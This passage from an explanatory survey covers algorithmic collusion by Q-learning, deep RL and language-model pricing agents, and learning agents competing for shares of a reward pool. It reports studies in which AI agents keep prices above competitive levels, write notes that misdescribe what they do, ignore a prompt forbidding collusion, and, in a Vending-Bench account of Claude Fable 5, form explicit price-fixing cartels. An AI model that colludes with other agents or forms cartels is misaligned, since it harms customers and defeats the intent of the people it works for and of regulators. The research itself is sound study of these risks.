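| Two firms, unpredictable demand | 70–80% |
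| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Some of the drop with more firms occurs because the programs learn less well. A third firm increases the table to about 50,000 entries, so the same amount of experimentation tests each entry fewer times. When the programs experimented more, the gain with three firms rose to about 75%.

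Random entry and exit disrupted the programs most. Fewer than 10% of those runs ended with each program giving its best reply to the other, and undercutting was often profitable. Agents come and go in many reward pools, so this result is probably a better guide to those pools than the two-firm result.

### The price war after a forced cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each trained pair to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

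When one program was forced to cut its price, a price war followed. In runs where both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The first program also kept its price low, and lowered it further if the forced cut had been small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

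Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish cheating and then to forgive it. Two further tests supported this. Programs without a memory of past prices, which cannot punish cheating, earned little more than the Nash profit, and so did programs that gave future profits little weight. With a δ of 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, most of which could have come from rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available price.

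### High prices without punishment

Prices can also stay high because programs fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable, which Abada and Lambin attribute to too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting too early may never try the cut, or may try it only while its rival is still choosing at random. However, in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, profits tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot, so more exploration does not necessarily lower prices.

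Asker, Fershtman and Pakes identify a different problem. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price a program has just charged. Suppose a short-sighted program in the market above last tried a price of 1.65 when its rival was charging 1.50, and earned 0.21. Both firms now charge 1.85 and earn 0.33. A cut to 1.65 would now earn 0.38, but the program's estimate for that price is still 0.21, so it keeps charging 1.85.

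A program that knew the demand formula could work out after every period what each of the other prices would have earned. It would see that a lower price would have earned 0.38, and cut its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that Asker and colleagues found this kind of updating brings short-sighted programs to the competitive price. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly attributes high prices under partial feedback to statistical mistakes. The size of the effect must depend on the market and the learning settings, since Calvano and colleagues' short-sighted programs priced close to the Nash level without this updating.

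Two programs' mistakes can also reinforce each other, as Banchio and Mantegazza show in a model of programs without memory. Suppose both programs happen to switch between 1.85 and 1.50 at the same times. Each records a profit of 0.33 at the high price and 0.23 at the low one, so it rates the high price as more profitable. Yet a firm that charged 1.50 while its rival stayed at 1.85 would earn 0.36. Neither program records that profit as long as their prices move together. The pairs of students in the 1,200-round experiment learned to hold back in a similar way.

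Ordinary pricing software might estimate from past sales how customers respond to a firm's price, then choose the price that looks most profitable. If the estimates ignore a rival's price and the two prices usually rise together, the firm loses few customers when it charges more, so it underestimates how many it would lose by raising its price alone. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that such systems can settle on high prices without any threats.

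These explanations suggest different remedies to a payer. Better information might lead agents to work harder if they stay idle because of bad estimates, but agents that fear punishment already know that extra work would earn them more for a round.

### Testing the trained pairs again

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined the punishment explanation by training 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million periods each. Their collusion index measures prices instead of profits, and runs from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the monopoly price. It averaged 0.668. This is consistent with the earlier profit gain of 85%, because profits level off near the monopoly price. Two firms that raise their prices two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price collect about 87% of the extra profit they would make at the monopoly price.

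The researchers switched off learning, repeated the forced price cut, and saw the same price war. The other program lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other program could only gain from a more expensive rival, but in 960 pairs it cut its own price, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices later recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction in the same market. It makes the price war weaker evidence that the programs had learned to deter undercutting, though it doesn't rule out punishment, because a strategy can punish any change from the usual prices.

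The recovery afterwards is even weaker evidence. Once learning stops, each pair of prices leads to only one next pair, so the programs must eventually settle into a fixed outcome or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same outcome or cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance. Even programs with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained programs.

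The programs also did badly against a partner that did punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each one with a simple program that charged a high price until its rival undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a table of this size can hold a proper punishment rule by writing two by hand, but training had not produced one.

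#### When cheating pays

Punishment made a single forced price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a program could still gain from a longer series of price changes that took its partner's reactions into account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such series against each partner's fixed strategy and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing as well as they could against their partner.

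That seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their pairs were playing best replies to each other at the prices they had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test covered only a single price change followed by a return to the program's usual strategy, which would miss a more elaborate plan. Training also makes some difference. When they trained five more pairs until the strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had, the best plan gained 10.4%. Undercutting in the right way was still clearly worthwhile, though five pairs is a very small sample.

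On this evidence, most of the trained pairs do not collude in the strict sense. The price war discourages one obvious form of cheating, but better forms would be profitable. The programs keep their prices high because they have never tried those better forms.

One reason the programs don't try them is that, as random choices become rarer, they spend nearly all their time at a few prices and gain little experience of anything else. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso predicted that a longer list of prices would leave the programs with less experience of each one and weaken coordination. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had seen a much smaller decline when they trained programs until the programs' strategies stopped changing.

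#### New partners

Coordination largely disappeared when the researchers paired programs from different training runs, because each program had learned to deal with one particular partner. Across 2,000 of these random matches, the collusion index averaged 0.134, a drop of 80%.

Learning was off in that test. Calvano and colleagues had re-matched their programs with learning on, and the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. If agents keep learning, a payer that reshuffles them between pools would therefore gain only temporarily unless it reshuffles them often.

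### What theory allows

Theory does not rule out programs that learn genuine punishment. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated games with any finite number of players and actions. It starts from equilibria in which each player remembers only a limited number of rounds and would lose by changing its strategy, whatever has happened so far, even in the middle of a punishment. If players are patient enough, such equilibria can give them almost any combination of payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than its rivals could hold it down to.

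They then prove that Q-learners can stay at any of these equilibria. If the programs' tables start close enough to the right values and the learning steps are small enough, the programs will, with high probability, keep choosing the equilibrium actions forever, even though they continue to experiment.

The condition about starting values is severe. Programs that already have a nearly correct punishment strategy are unlikely to lose it, but the theorem does not guarantee that programs starting from random choices will find one. The theorem also covers competitive outcomes. It therefore shows that collusion between Q-learners can last, but the 1,024 trained pairs suggest that ordinary training seldom produces collusion in its strict form.

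Whether high prices come from punishment or mistakes matters little under current competition law. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that many jurisdictions prohibit only explicit agreements to coordinate prices. Programs that have never communicated have made no such agreement, even though customers still pay the high price. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Forcing a price cut would not be a sufficient test, because it cannot distinguish punishment from a general tendency to return to the usual prices.

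### Other learning algorithms

Newer methods use neural networks instead of tables, so they can generalise from one price to similar prices. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the Q-learning table with a neural network, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probability of each price directly, in small steps.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods in three markets with two firms each. The approximate profit gains, from 20 runs per method, were:

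| Market | Q-learning with a table | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Cheapest firm gets every customer | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Same, but each firm has limited capacity | 50% | 30% | 34% |

The deep methods were more competitive throughout, though the difference was small in the market with limited capacity. Deng and colleagues suggest that DQN has trouble settling on high prices because it learns from randomly chosen past periods, which breaks the link between consecutive periods. They did not test this explanation separately.

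They also put a trained Q-learner, with its learning switched off, against a deep program that was still learning. In the logit market the Q-learner kept charging about 1.8 while its rival settled near 1.6. The deep program earned more than it would have at the monopoly price, and the Q-learner earned roughly the Nash profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculations predict this kind of exploitation.

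However, results for the same method can differ sharply. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) mentions a test in which PPO reached a profit gain of over 80% in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. Both studies used logit demand, but Deng and colleagues limited PPO to 15 prices, while Frick's market allows any price within a range. It is unclear whether this explains the different results. A payer should not assume that agents will compete just because they use a particular algorithm.

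Frick's main experiment used soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that decides how much to experiment in each situation. Over 100 runs of 50,000 periods, the average profit gain was about 30%. Firms choosing prices at random from the same range would have a gain of about 40%, because most of the range is above the Nash price.

The profit gain is therefore weak evidence about whether these programs coordinated. Frick's tests of one-period price cuts are more informative. In 36% of them, the cut did not increase profit because the rival responded to it. In the rest, the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a percent. Frick did not test the longer plans that were profitable against ordinary Q-learners.

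#### Would a firm choose a program that colludes?

Experimenters usually give both firms the same algorithm and settings. Real firms choose their own, and a program that cooperates with a copy of itself may lose money against a different program. Deng and colleagues found, for instance, that when two Q-learners had different learning rates, the faster learner charged less and earned more.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats firms' choice of program as a game. Each firm picks a type of trained program and a rule for how quickly it adapts, and the programs then compete for a limited time. When firms had equal costs, some equilibria led to high prices, so firms acting in their own interest could end up choosing Q-learners that collude.

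Collusion was weaker when the programs had less time together or started with pessimistic estimates. Unequal costs also reduced it substantially, whereas collusion had held up well under unequal costs among Calvano and colleagues' programs, which trained together. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the trained programs, which agrees with the later audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

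### People and programs in the same market

None of these simulations shows whether programs collude more than people would. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested both in the same simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less. Firms have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1, and the monopoly price is 4.

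Werner trained Q-learners against each other and picked one that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to resume cooperation after a price cut. This program then played against people without learning further. The 313 participants included some who made no decisions and simply received a program's earnings, so that undercutting a program still cost a real person money. Each market lasted for three games of 11 to 25 rounds, and the average prices were:

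| Firms in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

Two programs colluded far better than two people. With three firms, the programs' advantage disappeared as people gained experience. By their last game, groups of three people charged 2.40 on average, slightly more than the three programs.

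The selected program followed a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 in the previous round, and dropped to 1 if anyone had undercut. It went back to 4 only after a round when all firms had charged 1. Unlike the strategies in Calvano and colleagues' market, this rule is easy to recognise as punishment followed by forgiveness. Werner's two-firm programs had only 36 situations to learn about instead of 225, and the selected one had also experimented for much longer, which may be why it learned a cleaner rule.

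The rule works with two firms but fails with three, where cheating earns more than cooperating. Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. A firm that cheats by charging 3 earns 180, but then earns only 30 in a round at a price of 1 before the program cooperates again. Repeating this earns an average of 105 per round, which is less than cooperating earns. With three firms, each earns only 80 by cooperating, while a cheat facing two of these programs would alternate between 180 and 20, for an average of 100.

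Not everyone worked this out. Werner estimates that 29% of people used the cheating cycle against one program, where it lost them money, and another 29% used it against two programs, where it could earn more than cooperating. About half of the people who faced two programs still cooperated throughout.

Prices were lowest when two people shared a market with one program. The program returned to a price of 4 only if both people charged 1 in the same round and then both raised their prices in the next. They could not talk to each other, and most groups never managed it. A strategy that works well between identical programs can make cooperation harder in a mixed group.

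### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations that began using pricing software. The researchers had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They could therefore have counted a station as an adopter when its pricing changed for some other reason.

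Stations' margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, according to Frick's summary of the study. Margins did not change significantly at stations that adopted it alone. Deng and colleagues report that an early version of the study found an average increase of 9%. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the same pattern in local markets with two firms, where margins rose only after both had adopted.

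If the software had simply predicted demand better, a station using it alone should have benefited too. The pattern fits Werner's experiment, in which one program and one person charged about as much as two people, while two programs charged far more. But petrol margins can't show why prices rose. The stations' algorithms are secret, so the researchers could not force a price cut and watch the response, as they could in a simulation.

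Margins also rose slowly, over a couple of years. Frick notes that stations changed prices about once an hour, or roughly 17,500 times in two years. At that rate, Calvano and colleagues' programs would have needed about a century to finish learning, and Frick's nearly six years. The petrol software must have learned faster, trained in advance, or worked differently from either. Byrne and de Roos found that human petrol station managers took about as long to coordinate their prices, so the slow rise could also reflect learning by the people who ran the software.

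## Language models as price-setters

The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market started by choosing prices at random and needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a seller can give it a goal in plain English and let it set prices straight away.

### How a pricing agent works

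Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed an agent that several later studies have adapted. In every period, the language model receives a prompt containing:

- an instruction to maximise profit in the long run
- the product's cost and a price ceiling
- both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profits
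- the notes the agent wrote in the previous period.

The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. It needs the notes because it has no memory between periods. Its weights stay fixed during the experiment, so it can adapt to the market only through the text in its prompt.

The agents were not given the demand formula or told that their rival was a program. They could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

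### How a few words in the prompt changed prices

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two prompts. In both prompts, they told the agents to put long-run profit first and to explore different pricing strategies. They added in the first that the agents "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and in the second that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

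Prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts. With the first prompt they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' joint profit was close to the monopoly level. The second prompt gave the agents no new information, because agents with the first prompt could also state, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. The wording seems to have changed what they focused on. Fish and colleagues also report high prices with the newer GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

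A seller could therefore end up with collusive prices without wanting them, and asking the model would not help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no.

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reran early periods of each run after replacing an agent's plans with a warning about price wars and erasing its other notes. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Using sentences about undercutting instead lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the other notes can't explain both results. Each change is about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, which leaves most of the increase above the Nash price unexplained.

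Fish and colleagues also found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival did, especially with the first prompt. They interpret this as a sign of reward and punishment. However, a firm that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price after a rival's cut, because it has lost some customers to that rival.

### Markets with several different models

Rival sellers may well buy their pricing software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee put four sellers in a version of the same market and varied which language models set their prices. The models were the cheapest from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, set to the least reasoning each company allows. Lee tested 11 mixes, with 20 runs of 200 periods each.

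With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. As before, the profit gain is 0% at the Nash profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 periods.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
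| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |

The four GPT agents earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Each agent followed the others' latest moves, and prices never settled. In a fixed reward pool, the agents would lose nothing from a similar drift towards less and less work.

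Some of the Gemini markets went wrong in a similar way. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Under the demand formula, however, a firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much that period. The agents had misjudged the market, since fear of punishment could hardly explain passing up that gain when each firm was already earning less than half of the Nash profit.

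#### Who holds prices up and who profits

Gemini made prices higher in mixed markets mainly because its starting prices were so high. Prices fell quickly in the first 30 periods, and then Gemini and Claude almost stopped adjusting them. Markets that started with higher prices therefore tended to settle at higher prices.

The Gemini agents gained less from this than their rivals. In the markets they shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. After period 30, Gemini agents lowered their own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, so DeepSeek could keep undercutting them. In markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

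Mixing models isn't a reliable way to prevent high prices. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but Gemini and Claude together produced the highest profits. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects of particular mixes are also uncertain. The ranking applies to small, cheap models with one prompt, and would probably change with newer models.

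#### What the agent sees and how often it acts

The same language model can also behave differently depending on how a seller uses it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheapest firm gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms end up near the competitive price in this market. Agents that set a price every period, after seeing the full recent history of both firms' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. A second kind of agent saw summaries of its own profits and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each price in a range. Those agents moved towards the competitive price. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

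When the researchers mixed designs, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some customers before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling this collusion.

### A forced price cut in a copied market

None of these experiments shows whether agents would punish a rival that cut its price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this by copying a market while it is running. The copy includes the agents' histories, their notes and the random draws that help determine their later answers. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period. They then let both markets continue and compare how the other agent behaves in each.

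Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and one has to charge 1.63 in the copied market. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full, a response of 1 per unit. Some response is normal even without punishment. In this market, a firm maximizing only its current-period profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of its rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for both a response larger than that and a cut that loses money for the firm that made it.

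The test worked on agents known to punish. Q-learners responded by 1.3 per unit, and a language model prompted to punish cuts responded by 1.72. The forced cut lost money in both cases.

Tran and Yu also show why a correlation between rivals' prices is weak evidence of punishment. They told a language model to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish its rival. Its prices still followed its rival's, and more closely than those of Fish and colleagues' agents did.

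### Training against three kinds of rival

Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, inside the two-firm market. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, runs a group of sessions and makes a price more likely if it led to more profit than the group's average. Before training, the model typically charged 8.60 for a product that cost 1, and ignored its rival.

In self-play, the model learned to charge 1.50 almost every time, close to the Nash price, and still did not respond to price cuts. When the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the model kept adding 0.50 to the cost, so it had learned a fixed markup. Its copies never cheated in a regular way, so training gave it no incentive to learn how to respond to cheating.

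The researchers trained a second version of the model against a rival that always copied its last price. Undercutting this rival won customers for only one period before the rival matched the cut, so the model learned to keep its price near the monopoly level. When the researchers then paired it with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the Nash profit. But the model had not learned to punish undercutting. When one copy cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, so the cut was profitable. All three training runs ended this way.

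A third version trained against a rival that charged the monopoly price but cheated in about half of the periods by undercutting it by 10–25%. The model learned to copy the rival's last price. It never learned to start a sharp price war, which would have stopped the cheating for ten periods.

The researchers trained this third version nine times and paired each result with a copy of itself. In seven runs, both copies charged about 2.00, and each fully matched a 10% cut by the other. The cut lost money in four of these runs, though only narrowly in two, and was profitable in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. Enforcement therefore occurred in four of nine runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

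#### Why the model never started a price war

A price war would have earned the model about 5% more than copying the cheat, but it reduced profit at first and paid off only by preventing later cheating. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too few to learn from. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience.

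Tran and Yu forced a price war into one in ten of the model's responses during training, and the model learned to start price wars itself in all four runs. But in three of the runs, it did so only in situations similar to those in its training. Only one of the four pairs enforced its high price against a 10% cut.

The trained models also remained sensitive to their prompts. When the researchers added a line giving a "reference price" of 1.34, with no explanation, 12 of 19 trained models charged exactly that price in at least 90% of periods.

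### Equal profits, different strategies

The model trained against the copying rival and the model trained against the cheat each charged 2.00 when paired with itself, and each firm earned 0.333 per period. An observer with complete records of these prices and profits could not have told which pair would punish a price cut.

The difference appears if one firm cuts its price to 1.80 for a period and then goes back to 2.00:

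| | Its profit in the period of the cut | Its profit in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cut, and the rival ignores it | 0.421 | 0.333 |
| Cut, and the rival copies it | 0.421 | 0.237 |

The firm gains 0.088 from the price cut if its rival ignores it. If the rival copies the cut, the firm loses slightly more in the next period than it gained from cutting. After that, the two firms may settle at a lower price or keep taking turns charging the lower price. If they take turns, the firm that cut first is cheaper every other period, which is why the cut was still profitable in some pairs.

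Enforcement was weak partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price. If one firm cuts to 1.90 and the other matches it permanently, both earn 0.337, slightly more than before. If both end up at 1.60, each earns only 0.272. The experiments showed the same pattern. In most of the pairs, cuts of 2% or 5% raised the cutting firm's profit even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lowered it.

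These copies followed a rival's price up as well as down, whereas the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested cut their prices even after a rival raised its own. But Tran and Yu forced only single price cuts, so a longer series of price changes might still have been profitable against the copies, as it was against most of those Q-learners.

### Models with no training in the market

Language models rarely punished price cuts without special training or instructions to do so. Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents without either, and only GPT-5.2 qualified as a punisher. It matched a 10% price cut in full, except when told to care only about the current period. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was 14% above the Nash level, which could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues found high prices with GPT-5.2, which is more worrying,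 but Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

Most of the other models set prices that depended little on the market. With Tran and Yu's own prompt, changing the currency so that every amount was ten times as large shifted where their prices fell between the Nash and monopoly levels in six of seven cases, although it should have made no difference.

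The models' notes were also a poor guide to their behaviour. Several models' notes mentioned price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. In Lee's markets, Gemini's notes mentioned cooperation or coordination in 53% of periods, yet Gemini usually did not respond to a new undercut once prices had settled.

### Agents that can talk, and agents told not to collude

In all of these experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. Real agents may have other ways to coordinate, and a payer will sometimes want them to. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, 冷眸 reports that the cooperating agents found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The cooperating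 agents also produced about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Where both groups searched the same code, the cost per flaw was similar.

The same research found that agents could collude on prices through public signals, without contacting one another directly, so blocking private messages may not be enough to keep agents competing.

When agents can send messages, some arrange cartels openly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also dealt with other agents much more often, which may explain the difference. Its cartels look closer to the explicit agreements that competition law already prohibits than to the behavior in the silent pricing experiments.

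*Institutional AI* (2026) tested both outside enforcement and a prompt that forbade collusion, in markets where two firms choose quantities. These markets resemble a reward pool more closely than markets where firms set prices. According to Lee's summary, only the outside enforcement reduced collusion.

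## Learning agents that compete for shares

Setting prices is a somewhat different game from choosing how hard to work for a share of a pool. Fewer researchers have studied agents that learn in the share contest itself, or in the equivalent market where firms choose quantities, but their results apply more directly to reward pools.

### Replying to the last round

The simplest learner chooses the most profitable effort against its rivals' efforts in the previous round. By the rule given earlier, this is x = √(V·Y/c) − Y, where Y is the rivals' total effort. The learner assumes that its rivals will repeat those efforts and ignores later rounds, so it never reduces its effort in the hope that others will do the same.

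Suppose ten agents share a pool of 100, effort costs 1 per unit, and each agent starts at an effort of 8, just below the equilibrium of 9. The other nine agents' efforts total 72, so the first agent to revise raises its effort to 12.9. The second agent then faces a total of 76.9 and chooses 10.8, the third chooses 9.6, and the group approaches 9.

Ghosh and Goldberg base their proof of convergence for identical agents on a 2017 result by Christian Ewerhart. With V and c both equal to 1, the proof uses the function

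f = X³/3 − (the sum, over every pair of agents, of the product of their efforts)

where X is total effort. Differentiating f with respect to one agent's effort and setting the result to zero gives X² = Y, which is the best-reply rule in another form. Each reply therefore takes f to the lowest value that the agent can reach alone. The agents all move down the same valley, and the equilibrium is at the bottom. Ghosh extends the convergence result, by a different method, to agents whose costs rise ever faster with effort. They can move in any order, as long as every agent keeps getting a turn.

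It matters that the agents take turns revising their effort. If all ten revised at once, each would go from 8 to 12.9. Each would then face a rival total of 116, more than the whole pool is worth, so they would all stop working. Agents that revise together after every payday could therefore swing between overwork and idleness without intending to collude.

Unequal agents can fail to settle even when they take turns. Take two agents with costs of 1 and 9 per unit, for which the equilibrium efforts are 9 and 1. Assume that the cheaper agent makes a token effort of 0.1 whenever its rival is idle:

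| Cheaper agent's effort | Costlier agent's reply |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 8.8 | 1.08 |
| 9.3 | 0.86 |
| 8.4 | 1.26 |
| 10.0 | 0.55 |
| 6.9 | 1.86 |
| 11.8 | 0 |

When the lower-cost agent's effort exceeds 11.1, the higher-cost agent cannot make a profit and drops out. The lower-cost agent then cuts its effort to 0.1, its rival returns, and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium, the product of the slopes of the two reply curves is −(r − 1)²/(4r), where r is the ratio of the agents' costs. Small swings grow if this product is below −1, which happens when one agent's cost is more than about 5.8 times the other's. Such cycles can also occur without the token effort, as in Ghosh's example with rising costs, where neither agent ever becomes idle.

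More gradual learning removes the problem. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) proves that unequal agents converge if they move smoothly towards their best replies. The proof shows that the total profit agents lose by not playing their best replies shrinks to zero. Agents that take small enough steps, or reply to their rivals' average past effort, also reach the equilibrium. The two agents in the table would settle at 9 and 1 if each moved only halfway to its best reply every round. Many real agents adjust gradually anyway, such as Bitcoin miners who buy machines a few at a time.

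### Learning from hindsight

Another family is the no-regret algorithms. Over a long run, such an algorithm earns on average at least as much as it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by its rivals.

An algorithm of this kind cannot stay in a slowdown. In the earlier example, two agents kept their efforts at 1 and each earned 49 a round. Either could have earned 81 by raising its effort to 9, so each has a regret of 32 a round. The calculation holds the partner's past efforts fixed, so it ignores any retaliation that the higher effort might have provoked.

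*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that, if every agent in the share contest uses a no-regret algorithm, each agent's average profit converges to its profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium. This is the most reassuring result for a payer, but it requires all the agents to learn this way.

Ben Mazziane and colleagues study agents that value the first part of their share most, such as mobile operators bidding for bandwidth. In simulations with up to 20 agents playing best replies, bids settled within 15 rounds even though all agents moved at once. No agent dropped out, because each valued its first small share of bandwidth so highly. When agents in the same group used different learning rules, their bids sometimes did not settle, but their average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium level.

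Other researchers have used learning programs to calculate equilibria in contests. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) does this for two bidders in Tullock contests. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) trains neural networks by trial and error in two-stage elimination contests, and the networks' strategies end close to equilibrium. These studies show that programs can learn to compete, but they don't test whether programs would learn to hold back, because each contest is separate, so an agent cannot punish a rival in the next one.

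### Q-learners that choose quantities

A Q-learner has no such guarantee, because it updates only the action it has just taken. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008), Waltman and Kaymak put Q-learners in a market where firms choose how much to produce, twelve years before Calvano and colleagues published their pricing experiment. Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* describes the design in full. The market price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Two firms would together produce 24 units in the Nash equilibrium and 18 if they maximised their joint profit. The Q-learners played for a million rounds, experimenting less over time.

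Waltman and Kaymak's learning programs generally earned more than the Nash profit, though less than a full cartel would. Waltman and Kaymak call any such outcome collusive, but most of the programs had no memory of earlier rounds, so this was not collusion in the strict sense.

A small example shows how programs without memory can end up producing little. Two of them share a pool of 100, can choose an effort of 5 or 25, and care only about the current round:

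| | Partner chooses 5 | Partner chooses 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses 5 | 45.0 | 11.7 |
| Agent chooses 25 | 58.3 | 25.0 |

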